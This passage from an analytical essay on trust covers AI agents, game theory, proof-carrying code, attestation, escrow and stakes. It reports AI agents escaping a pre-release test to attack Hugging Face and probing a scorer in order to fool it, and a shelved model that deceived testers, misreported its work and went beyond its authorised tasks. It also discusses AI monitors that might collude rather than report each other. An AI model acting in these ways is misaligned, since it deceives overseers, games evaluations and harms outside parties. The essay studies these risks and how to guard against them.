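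Investigators also disagree about what the agents were trying to do, which affects what to expect next time. OpenAI describes them as searching for the answers to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Keeping answers off the internet should remove much of the incentive if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, agents might attack any system they expect to contain information about the scorer.

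METR's evidence is also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools that they call "often-unreliable" to analyse about 1,300 very long sessions. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

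The tests ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could reduce attacks on outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for customers, although the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. A test of the customer version could therefore have produced excellent results while the research version remained dangerous.

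The main model involved was unreleased, but that made no difference to Hugging Face. A pre-release test takes place before customers use a model, but if agents can escape the test, outsiders are exposed to harm as soon as it begins. Detection was also slow. Agents got onto the internet on July 8, and the alarm that led OpenAI to the break-in came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

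### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI responded differently to a warning in September, announcing on the 28th that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

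Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety tests, which OpenAI hasn't named. Mint adds that the model had improved in being less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence had also contributed to the July incident, when agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the message board.

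The June warning went to OpenAI staff who had to decide whether to interrupt a running test, and they may have seen the behaviour as a problem with the test rather than evidence about the model. In September, the warning came from results that were directly relevant to whether to release the model, and the company had a standard to compare them with.

OpenAI also responded much faster to an incident in September than it had in July. Mint reports that on September 20 a different model got past its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent can still do a lot in that time.

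Shelving a major product is expensive, so it is more believable that OpenAI took the test results seriously. But that doesn't show the tests were right. Customers never used the model, so nobody can compare its test results with its behavior in use, which is a common problem with prevented harms.

### Checking forecasts against conduct

A developer can find out how well tests predict conduct by recording its forecasts before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues fix the types of misbehaviour and the grading method in advance, forecast a rate for each type, and apply the same grading to real use. They also compare their forecasts with the assumption that nothing will change, which shows that their median error of 1.5 is less impressive than it would look alone.

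The study by Williams and colleagues is a good start, but only its forecasts for GPT-5.4 came close to meeting this standard. The researchers finalized those forecasts before looking at the data from real use, but they used a method they had changed after the model's release. The results for earlier models were entirely retrospective. Stronger evidence would come from a series of releases in which the developer gave its forecasts to an outside body beforehand and published all the misses.

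Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all lies in the replays and half in real use, the forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. Someone therefore has to independently check a sample of the grader's decisions, including sessions where it found nothing wrong.

Monitors need the same check, because alarms don't show what a monitor missed. Suppose an agent performs a million actions without an alarm, and investigators examine a random 3,000 and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the million could still include about 1,000 harmful actions.

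Outsiders can do only part of this work. As OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence comes from private conversations that companies usually can't share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time. An outside group could use this method to make rough forecasts about several companies' models, but it would still need each company to publish the actual rates.

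Even with full access, comparing predicted rates of misbehaviour with actual rates works best when the misbehaviour is as common as calculator hacking. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are too rare for this comparison. Developers could instead forecast how often agents will contact one another without permission or try to leave a test environment, then count how often they do. OpenAI could have begun counting both in May.

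## Can future conduct be fixed and verified in advance?

Tests and monitoring help a trustor estimate what an actor will probably do. The buyer of the $20,000 item would not need an estimate if the seller had already ensured delivery in a way the buyer could check. Suppose the seller puts the item in a glass-fronted locker that opens only when the buyer's payment arrives. The seller's record, debts and character then don't affect whether the buyer gets the item, because even a thief who used the locker would have to give up the item.

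The buyer still has to know that the lock works as described, that this locker has that lock, and that nobody can empty the locker between the buyer's last check and the payment. Computer scientists have worked on versions of all three problems.

### Giving up the option to cheat

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why an actor might want fewer choices. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, but the seller has no reason to believe him if he just announces that limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller can work out that he would rather lose the house.

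The buyer has made a commitment, meaning he has deliberately and visibly restricted his later choices. A secret bet would restrict him just as much, but it wouldn't influence the seller. The bet must also be hard to cancel. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to accept $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Betting with many people would make this harder, because the seller would have to find and persuade them all.

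Commitment also makes promises believable. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation, because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. Both would gain if the prisoner could bind himself to silence, but an ordinary promise would not be enough. The prisoner might have to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him.

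A penalty such as the $5,000 works only if it outweighs the gain from cheating. Removing the option to cheat avoids that comparison. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island free of military bases may have to make it useless for bases. But he notes that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Software offers a way in some cases, because a program's text determines what the program will do, and others can read that text before the program runs.

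### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows what such reading makes possible. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma played once. With the payoffs from Frank's experiment ($2 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing), two players who care only about money both defect and get $1 each.

Now suppose that each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise. If the first player submits it, the second player's options look like this:

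| The second player submits | First program | Second program | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | Cooperates | $2 |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | $1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | $0 |
| The same program with an extra comment | Defects | Defects | $1 |

Any change to the text makes the first program defect, and the second player can then get at most $1. So neither player gains by switching programs if the other doesn't. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players may not choose the better pair. But a player loses nothing by trying Tennenholtz's program against one that always defects, since both players get $1 either way.

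Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. Suitable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. Economists already had similar results, called folk theorems, for repeated games, in which players behave well because they would lose future gains by cheating. The programs can sustain such outcomes in a single game, without reputation, so they could work for strangers who have no record and will never meet again.

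Comparing texts is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other even if both followed Tennenholtz's rule. Later researchers replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which looks for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its rules of proof never prove anything false.

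Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose a formal system can prove that, if a certain statement has a proof, the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' text, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and the programs then find that proof. The 2016 work gives a version of the theorem for programs with limited time to search, and the argument succeeds when the limit is generous enough.

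Programs can also simulate each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If that probability is 5 percent, two such programs simulate each other in a chain that averages 20 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, so the one simulating it cooperates too, as does every earlier program in the chain. An opponent that always defects would average $1.10, well below the $2 it would get by cooperating.

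The method is easy to program. But according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program that uses it to simulate two opponents starts a rapidly growing number of simulations. At 5 percent, each simulation would start 1.9 more on average. Researchers also need a rule for programs that never finish. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), such a program can count as defecting.

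All of these results assume that players make the moves their programs output. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be able to carry out those moves. A seller's program could print "ship the item" without the seller shipping anything. The theory fits better where the program controls the thing at stake. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can inspect one another. A smart contract can hold and release digital money, but it can't deliver physical goods.

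Commitments that help two parties trust each other can also hurt a third. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. These promises remove a rival's reason to cut prices and can lead every seller to charge what a monopolist would, even though they sound good for customers.

### A proof that arrives with the program

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem which implies that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. Suppose a tool could determine, for every program, whether it would ever pay a certain thief. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X, blocks any payments X would make, and pays the thief if X finishes. The tool's answer about the new program would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine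 this for all programs, so the tool can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

But a trustor can refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof of safety, so it doesn't have to judge every program. This excludes some harmless programs, but a programmer who wants a program accepted can write one that is easy to prove safe. For example, Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so anybody can see that they will finish.

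*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) turned this idea into a working method. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which states exactly what a program may do and under what conditions. The producer writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer then derives a logical statement from the program that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy, and checks that the proof establishes this statement. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program is still safe.

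The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how its author has behaved. The method is also practical, because the producer has to find the proof only once, and checking it is usually much easier than finding it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select which network data an application receives. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Necula reports that the filters then ran ten times faster than equivalents in a widely used system that checked programs' memory use as they ran.

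The proof covers only what the policy states. Necula's main example is a program that adds up a list of numbers. The proof shows that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and that it returns an integer if it finishes. A program that returned zero for every list would satisfy the same policy, and so would one that ran forever. The recipient can demand a stronger proof, but somebody has to think of each requirement and state it precisely.

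Necula doubted that his way of producing proofs would work for programs of realistic size. He thought a more promising approach was for compilers to produce the proofs while translating programs into machine instructions. He also noted that producers can make a proof easier by adding checks to the program. For example, if a program tests whether each memory address is in bounds before using it, the producer can easily prove that the program never accesses memory out of bounds.

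A company could use the same method with the invoice-paying agent by putting a short, ordinary program between the agent's language model and the bank. The program would reject any payment to an account that isn't on a list of approved suppliers. Nobody can supply such a proof for the model, whose behaviour comes from training, but the proof would need to cover only the program, and it would hold whatever the model's output. The program wouldn't stop the agent from paying an approved supplier $20,000 for goods that never arrived.

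### Which program is running?

A proof about one program gives no assurance about the other party if it runs a different one. Remote attestation addresses this by having a computer report what software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

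An isolated part of the computer, such as a security chip with its supporting software, records measurements of the other software, typically short fingerprints computed from the code. It signs a report of these measurements with a secret key that the measured software can't reach, which prevents that software from forging a report about itself. A verifier compares the report with a policy and tells the relying party, such as a bank, whether the computer passed. Measurement is often done in layers. Code in permanent memory measures the program that starts the computer, and that program measures the operating system before handing over control.

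An attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it behaves well. Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The verifier's policy defines what counts as good. If the approved version contains a flaw, every computer running it will still pass. A client who wants more assurance can use a proof to learn what a program can do and attestation to check that the other party is running that program.

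The client also has to trust the hardware and whoever made it. An attacker who obtains the signing key can forge reports. Manufacturers often have to install these keys in a factory and protect them in transit with other keys, which somebody must already have installed securely. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this regress and say that manufacturers commonly rely on physical security as well as cryptography, which in some factories means locked doors.

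### Between the check and the act

Even a perfect check only shows what was true when it was made. Programmers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose a program that can change any file on a shared computer saves a document for a user named Ann. It checks that Ann is allowed to change report.txt, then opens report.txt and writes her text. After the check, but before the program opens the file, Ann replaces report.txt with a link with the same name to the computer's password file. The program then overwrites the passwords, even though the check was correct when it was made.

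The interval may last less than a thousandth of a second, but Ann can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, she has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Speeding up the program would shorten the interval without removing it.

The remedy is to check and act in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. The program can set aside its special permissions and open the file with only Ann's. The operating system then finds the file, checks whether Ann may change it and opens it in a single operation. The program writes to that same file even if Ann afterwards changes what the name refers to.

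The invoice agent could have the same flaw. If the short program approves a payment to "Smith Supplies" at noon and the bank looks up that name at five o'clock, a fraudster has five hours to change the account number. The company can close this gap by having the bank check the account number against the approved list when it moves the money. The marketplace buyer has a similar problem if an inspector examines the item on Monday and the seller posts it on Tuesday. If the inspector sealed the item in a box and posted it right after examining it, the seller would have no chance to swap it, though the buyer would then have to trust the inspector.

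Attestation has this weakness too. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the time when a measured value arose from the times when the computer reported it, the verifier judged it and the relying party acted. Suppose a computer measures its software at 9:00, reports at noon and receives a pass valid for an hour. A bank that acts on the pass at 12:50 relies on a measurement nearly four hours old. The verifier can send an unpredictable number for the computer to include in its signed report. This proves that the computer signed the report after receiving the number, but not that it measured the software after receiving it.

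Atomic operations suit short, well-defined acts. A buyer can combine paying and opening a locker in a single step, but a company that hires a bookkeeper for a year can't check the bookkeeper's honesty and receive a year's work at the same instant. It has to repeat the check before each important act, or keep what it checked from changing all year. Preventing change is possible for a locked box, but much harder for a person or for software that needs regular updates.

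### Who checks the rules?

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can't work for AI agents and propose replacing it with rules that constrain agents in advance. Under the configuration binding described earlier, any change to an agent's parts would trigger a new evaluation. Monitors would also compare the agent's actions with a declared specification of what it may do, and watch for sudden changes in its usual behaviour. If the agent departed from its specification, the system would automatically restrict it, isolate it or shut it down.

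Enforcing rules in advance guards against some harms better than relying on a reputation. If a bank only allows payments to listed accounts, an agent with 1,000 perfect payments can't steal $20,000 by sending it to an unlisted one. The rule also works on the agent's first day, when the agent has no record.

But not every part of the proposal provides that kind of protection. Configuration binding shows that an agent has changed, and the new evaluation then has to rely on tests. A monitor prevents a theft only if it can stop the payment before the money moves. Hu and colleagues present their proposal as a change of direction rather than a finished design. They acknowledge that agents may learn to evade monitors that look for behavioural patterns, and that nobody has explored how the mechanisms would work together.

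They also say little about who would write and check the specifications. An operator could declare that its agent may pay any invoice under $50,000, and the theft of $20,000 would then comply with the rules. In Necula's example, the compiler's designer or another trusted person writes the safety policy. The proof checker can be very simple, with a core of only a couple of pages of code, so a recipient who distrusts it could pay someone to read it or write a second one. No proof can show that the policy includes everything its author wanted, because those wishes exist only in the author's head until someone writes them down. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the policy can defeat the whole system without altering the software it measures.

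The checkers could also side with the agents. Some plans for controlling AI systems have agents monitor one another, and Duclaux and colleagues model the danger as a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means that neither agent reports the other. In their experiments with simple programs, the agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The openness that helps a client verify an agent could therefore also help two agents verify that neither will report the other. These small formal games are limited evidence, but they are a good reason not to let an agent and its monitor inspect each other freely.

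The constraints set in advance that Hu and colleagues hope will make agents' trustworthiness irrelevant instead transfer the need for trust to the people who write the rules, make the hardware and can change either. This can be an improvement, because a rule-writer or chip-maker is usually a company with a name, a long history and business to lose, so it meets most of Hu and colleagues' conditions for reputation to work. But thousands of agents may depend on the same company, and one mistake in its rules would affect all of them.

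Strict rules also prevent some things that the trustor wants. If a supplier changes banks, a payment program that rejects every new account would leave a genuine $20,000 bill unpaid. The company could let an employee add accounts to the list, but a fraudster would then try to deceive the employee instead of the agent. The company could stop many such frauds by requiring the employee to confirm the change with the supplier, using a phone number already on file, but a dishonest employee could skip the call.

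## Can losses be limited, or betrayal made unprofitable?

The company can't be sure its employee will make every phone call, but it can limit the loss from a skipped call. If the payment program sends no more than $500 to a new account in its first month, a fraudster who gets onto the approved list takes $500 instead of $20,000.

This limit works despite all three parts of the temporal gap. Earlier misconduct may have gone unreported, the employee may have changed, and perhaps nobody has seen how he or she handles a large sum, but the loss in the first month is still at most $500. The downside is lost or delayed business, since a genuine new supplier with a $20,000 bill has to wait.

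A cap has to cover everything an actor could do before somebody stops it. If the program allowed $500 per payment, with no monthly limit, a thief could take $20,000 in 40 payments. Copies create the same problem. The 10,000 identical agents in the earlier example each paid only one $20 invoice a day, but a trick that fooled them all cost $200,000.

Buyers can sometimes limit how much they can lose by splitting an order. Someone who needs $20,000 worth of tiles could pay for them in 40 batches, each after the previous one arrives. A seller who cheats on the last batch then gets only $500. Someone buying a single $20,000 item can't do this.

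### Starting small

A trustor can also begin with a low cap and raise it as the relationship goes well. Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) model two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly choose how much is at stake, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria of the 2002 model, the stakes start small and grow, and partners of different types separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, because a small enough first stake keeps the loss from betrayal small, even when betrayal is likely. Hua and Watson's *Starting Small in Project Choice* (2022) studies a one-sided version, in which one party sets the size of a project and only the other knows how much he would gain from betrayal.

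Raising the stakes gradually screens out impatient cheats. Like Sobel's enemy, a cheat waits only if the sums grow fast enough to make up for the delay. An impatient cheat therefore steals while little is at stake, and the buyer never deals with him again.

Raising the amount at stake more slowly screens out more cheats but takes longer. If the amount grows by 10 percent a month, cheats with a monthly discount factor below 0.91 steal early, and the amount takes about six years to rise from $20 to $20,000. At 5 percent, cheats with a factor below 0.95 steal early, but the rise takes nearly 12 years.

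A cheat who is patient enough to outwait the buyer can eventually steal $20,000. But the same patience may keep him honest if trade continues at that level. With a profit of 5 percent and a monthly discount factor of 0.97, delivering every month is worth 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67 times the payment he could steal. If the $20,000 payment is the last one, or he privately plans to leave, he does better by stealing it. Starting small therefore works much better for a long partnership than for a series of small deals leading up to one large one.

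Raising the stakes gradually narrows the part of the gap between past and present conduct that comes from unfamiliar situations, since each step is only slightly larger than one the seller has already passed. The trustor is still exposed to a seller who changes after reaching the highest stakes.

Small deals also show whether a partner is competent, which a cheat can't fake by behaving well until a larger deal comes along. A supplier that can't make the goods will fail a trial order whatever its intentions. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, describe firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it could manage a large project.

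A trustor may sometimes prefer not to find out who the cheats are. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives the example of a manufacturer who recommends prices to a retailer whose aims may differ. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly near the end. In the meantime, a biased retailer sometimes follows the advice so that the manufacturer will keep sharing good information. The manufacturer benefits from this and doesn't want to expose the retailer early, because useful communication would then end.

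Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, tested starting small by having pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice. Pairs earned most when about 60 percent of the total stakes were in the second game. In their theory, postponing too much would backfire because a selfish player will cooperate in a low-stakes first game to reach a valuable second one. First-round cooperation therefore reveals less about the player just when defecting becomes more tempting. Pairs also earned more when the players had chosen how to divide the stakes than when a computer had chosen the same division.

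Gradual trust can also leave honest partners worse off. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, found in both theory and experiments that it sometimes lowers joint earnings compared with a choice between full trust and none. Honest partners miss out on some trade until they reach the level where they could safely have started.

### Escrow and delayed payment

Escrow is probably the best protection for the buyer of the $20,000 item. A seller who never sends the item doesn't get paid, so the buyer no longer has to estimate the chance of non-delivery.

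The buyer now has to trust whoever holds the money, and the drug-market exit scams showed that the holder may steal it. A licensed escrow company is easier to sue, and it handles enough large payments for its record to be relevant to this payment. Somebody also has to settle disputes, because a dishonest seller could send a brick instead of the item, and a dishonest buyer could receive the item and claim it was a brick.

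Escrow for AI agents has the same weak point. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026 in which a client puts the payment for a task into escrow and an evaluator decides whether the agent receives it. An agent that can deceive or bribe the evaluator can get paid without doing the task.

A marketplace can protect buyers of small items by delaying its payments to sellers. If it holds every payment for the three weeks that buyers take to complain, it can still refund the $2,400 that a thief could otherwise collect in that time. This also works for larger frauds, because if a thief attracts ten times as many orders, the marketplace holds ten times as much money.

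Delayed payment deals directly with late reporting. Reports still arrive after the seller has cheated, but before the seller is paid. Honest sellers have to finance their stock for an extra three weeks. If they borrow at 1 percent a month, this costs about 0.7 percent of sales, or roughly a seventh of a 5 percent profit margin.

A delay works only if it is longer than the time it takes to discover the misconduct. Frauds by employees typically last a year before anyone detects them, and few suppliers would wait a year for their money. The act must also be reversible. An operator can make an AI agent's deletions reversible by moving the files to a store that keeps them for 30 days, though this uses some disk space. But a delay can't undo a leak, because people who have read the secret will still know it.

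### Capping payments to fake identities

Capping how much each seller can receive in advance doesn't limit total losses when one thief can pose as thousands of sellers. With a $20 cap, a thief with 10,000 identities can take $200,000. This matters for AI agents on open networks, where a new identity and a perfect rating can each cost very little.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits the total a thief can take across all their identities. Each agent trusts other agents up to a set amount of money. If agent A trusts B with $100 and B trusts C with $60, A can pay C up to $60, even though A and C have never dealt with each other. Until A reports how the job went, the system reserves the payment amount on both links, so no other payment can rely on the same trust.

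If A is satisfied, the system frees the reserved amount and adds a direct link from A to C worth as much as the payment. If A complains, the system permanently removes the reserved amount from the links. If A gives neutral feedback or misses the deadline, the system frees the amount but adds nothing. C receives the money at once and A's complaint doesn't bring it back, so the system isn't an escrow service.

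Suppose the links from honest agents to a thief's group add up to $20. Every payment from an honest agent to the group must cross one of those links, so the group can take at most $20 at any one time. Creating another 10,000 identities doesn't raise this limit, however much trust the thief declares between the group's identities. The guarantee assumes that the agents chosen to supply the network's initial trust are honest.

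Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They then added up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed at its limit, while two comparison policies that set payment limits from feedback allowed 10,000 times as much. Since the limit follows from a mathematical proof, the test mainly shows that the software implements it correctly. A payment over a direct link cost about 4 to 21 cents.

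The cap also blocks many honest payments. On the Ethereum-based network, only 50 of 100 sampled payments went through under the loosest settings reported. Another 44 were impossible at any setting because the links couldn't carry enough money. On a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, all 100 sampled payments succeeded with the same settings. The system is therefore much more practical in a well-connected market than in today's.

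Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system limits the loss at one moment rather than the total over time. A thief can do an honest $1,000 job, gain $1,000 of trust from the satisfied client, and steal later. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system frees the trust that the thief used, so it can be used again. But new sellers must pay a non-refundable fee equal to their initial trust, so someone who steals only that amount just recovers the fee.

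Dishonest buyers can use up honest agents' trust with false complaints, but the system limits the damage in proportion to what they have paid honest agents. If a payment can cross at most six links, each dollar paid can destroy no more than $5 of trust between honest agents. The attack could still cost the buyer little, because an honest seller might refund the dollar. A buyer can also reserve trust, let the deadline pass and reserve it again, which blocks other people's payments without destroying any trust.

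### Bonds and price premiums

A trustor can make betrayal unprofitable instead of limiting what an actor can take. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a bond for police officers and others whom criminals might bribe. A new officer would pay in a sum roughly matched to the temptation to take bribes, receive the interest as extra salary, and get the sum back as a pension. An officer dismissed for corruption would lose it. Because the pension is at risk until the last day of work, it can deter corruption even when an officer has no future wages left to lose. But honest recruits without savings might not be able to afford the bond.

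Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how a higher price can replace a deposit. Customers pay more than a good product costs to make, and a firm that sells them a bad one loses the extra profit on all its future sales. Rival firms compete for that profit by spending on things they couldn't resell, such as advertising and a distinctive shop front. Customers can see this spending and infer how much a firm would lose by cheating them.

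A premium is an expensive way to protect one unusual sale. The marketplace seller would make $19,000 more by cheating on the $20,000 item than by delivering it. The seller's future business is worth 20 times the monthly profit, so monthly profit would have to rise from about $173 to $950 to match that gain. This would require raising prices on all the $20 orders by about 22 percent, even if no customers left. Buyers of cheap items would be paying to protect another buyer's $20,000, and a seller who was secretly about to retire could still steal it.

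### How large must a stake be?

A stake, like Becker and Stigler's bond, is money that an actor deposits in advance and forfeits on proven misconduct. Let G be what the actor gains by betraying someone instead of dealing honestly, and p the probability that someone detects and proves the betrayal. An actor who is caught keeps G but loses the stake, S, and the continuation value of its reputation, L. An actor who cares only about average earnings will stay honest if

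p(S + L) ≥ G

Dividing by p and subtracting L gives the smallest stake that works:

S ≥ G/p − L

Suppose the actor could gain $10,000 by betrayal, the probability of detection is 0.8, and the lost business is worth $2,000. The stake must then be at least $10,000/0.8 − $2,000, or $10,500. It has to exceed the gain because one betrayal in five goes unpunished. If only half of betrayals were detected, the stake would have to be at least $18,000, and if only one in ten were, at least $98,000.

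The stake can be much smaller if the stolen money is recovered. If an actor who is caught also has to return the $10,000, the average gain from betrayal is only $2,000, and a stake of $500 is enough. Delayed payment makes the gain easier to recover, so it works well with a stake.

The condition doesn't depend on the actor's record, so a stake can deter someone who has recently fallen into debt or has never faced such a large temptation, provided the trustor estimated G correctly. Reports can also arrive late, as long as the stake is still locked up. If a seller can withdraw a deposit after one week, they have little to fear from complaints that take three weeks to arrive.

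For the $20,000 item, the marketplace seller would need a stake of $19,000 − $3,500, or $15,500, even if detection were certain. That is about seven and a half years of the seller's profit, and the seller probably doesn't have it.

### What stakes cost honest actors

Locking up money has a cost even for actors who never lose it. Gatta and colleagues include this cost in their model, in which an agent's stake is proportional to the trade it handles. They calculate the share of trade, k, at which stealing no longer brings an immediate gain:

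k = (θ − f − r/v)/(1 − a)

The agent could steal a share θ of its trade, or earn a fee f by being honest. After a theft it would have to pay r to re-enter the market. The most trade it could attract is v, and a is the cost of locking up each dollar for one period.

With one set of values from the simulations, scaled to an agent that handles $10,000 a month, the agent could steal $7,000 or earn $600 in fees. Re-entering the market costs $500, and locking up money costs 3 percent a month. To make theft no more profitable than honesty, the stake has to be at least ($7,000 − $600 − $500)/0.97, or about $6,080. Higher fees reduce the required stake by making honesty more profitable, and higher re-entry costs reduce it by making theft less profitable. A higher cost of locking up money increases it.

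This threshold leaves out the effort of honest work, which makes honesty less attractive, and future earnings, which can make a much smaller stake sufficient. With steady trade, a discount factor of 0.9 and no stake, honesty is worth $600/0.1, or $6,000, while theft brings $6,500. A stake of $1,000 costs $30 a month and lowers the value of honesty to $5,700, but it lowers the value of theft to $5,500. The agent then stays honest as long as a new identity would be worth less than $200. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations with slowly changing reputations, raising the stake from zero to 30 percent of trade eventually made theft unprofitable at every level of reputation.

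Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that always behave honestly, a larger stake never increases the effort they put into their service and can reduce it. With a larger stake, an agent must lock up more money for each extra dollar of trade, so a better reputation is worth less to it. If locking up the stake cost more than the agent earned in fees, honest work would lose money. Gatta and colleagues suggest that raising the stake could then encourage theft, but they leave the question to future work.

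They recommend the smallest stake that still prevents theft. The market can also reduce the burden by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses. Such assets need some care, because one like the market's own digital token might lose its value in the scandal after a theft, so losing the stake would be a weaker penalty.

### Actors who can't pay

Liability works like a stake that the victim collects through a court after the harm. Honest actors don't have to lock up any money, but the victim has to find whoever caused the harm, prove the case and collect the damages. Like a stake, liability can deter an actor whose situation has changed, but the deterrent is limited to what the actor can pay.

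In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when an actor can't pay for all the harm it might cause, which he called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident. A $100,000 safety system would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $250,000. But the firm can lose only $1 million, so the system would reduce its own expected loss by just $5,000, and the firm doesn't buy it. The firm also has too little reason to give up the dangerous activity or to insure against the full harm.

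Governments can require such firms to hold enough assets or buy insurance. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can check firms' precautions and charge careful firms less. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless firms the same, and firms may have even less reason to take precautions. The insurer therefore needs good leading signals, such as inspections of the equipment that prevents accidents.

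To deter deliberate betrayal, the stake has to outweigh what the actor gains, which can be far less than what the victims lose. Suppose someone offers a refinery worker $10,000 to disable an alarm, and the resulting explosion could cost billions. On the earlier figures, a stake of $10,500 would make the bribe unprofitable. A stake the worker can afford may therefore prevent a deliberate disaster, though it would cover very little of the victims' losses if one happened.

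If the harm is irreversible, such as a death, a stake protects the victim only if it deters the betrayal. Forfeiting it afterwards may punish the actor and discourage others, but it can't restore what the victim lost. The larger and less reversible the harm, the more a trustor should rely on limits that hold even if the incentives fail.

Some actors also don't care enough about money for a financial stake to deter them. Harold Shipman risked his career and his freedom every time he killed a patient, so a deposit would hardly have stopped him. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. A financial stake might have made their developer more careful, but it would have given the agents no clear reason to stop. Requiring two people to sign for dangerous drugs, or keeping a system physically disconnected from a network, restricts what such actors can do whatever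 their motives.

### Mistaken and corrupt judges

Someone has to decide when an actor forfeits its stake, and that person can be wrong. Let e be the probability that an honest actor wrongly loses both its stake and its reputation in a given deal. Honest dealing then has an average cost of e(S + L), so the stake deters betrayal only if

S ≥ G/(p − e) − L

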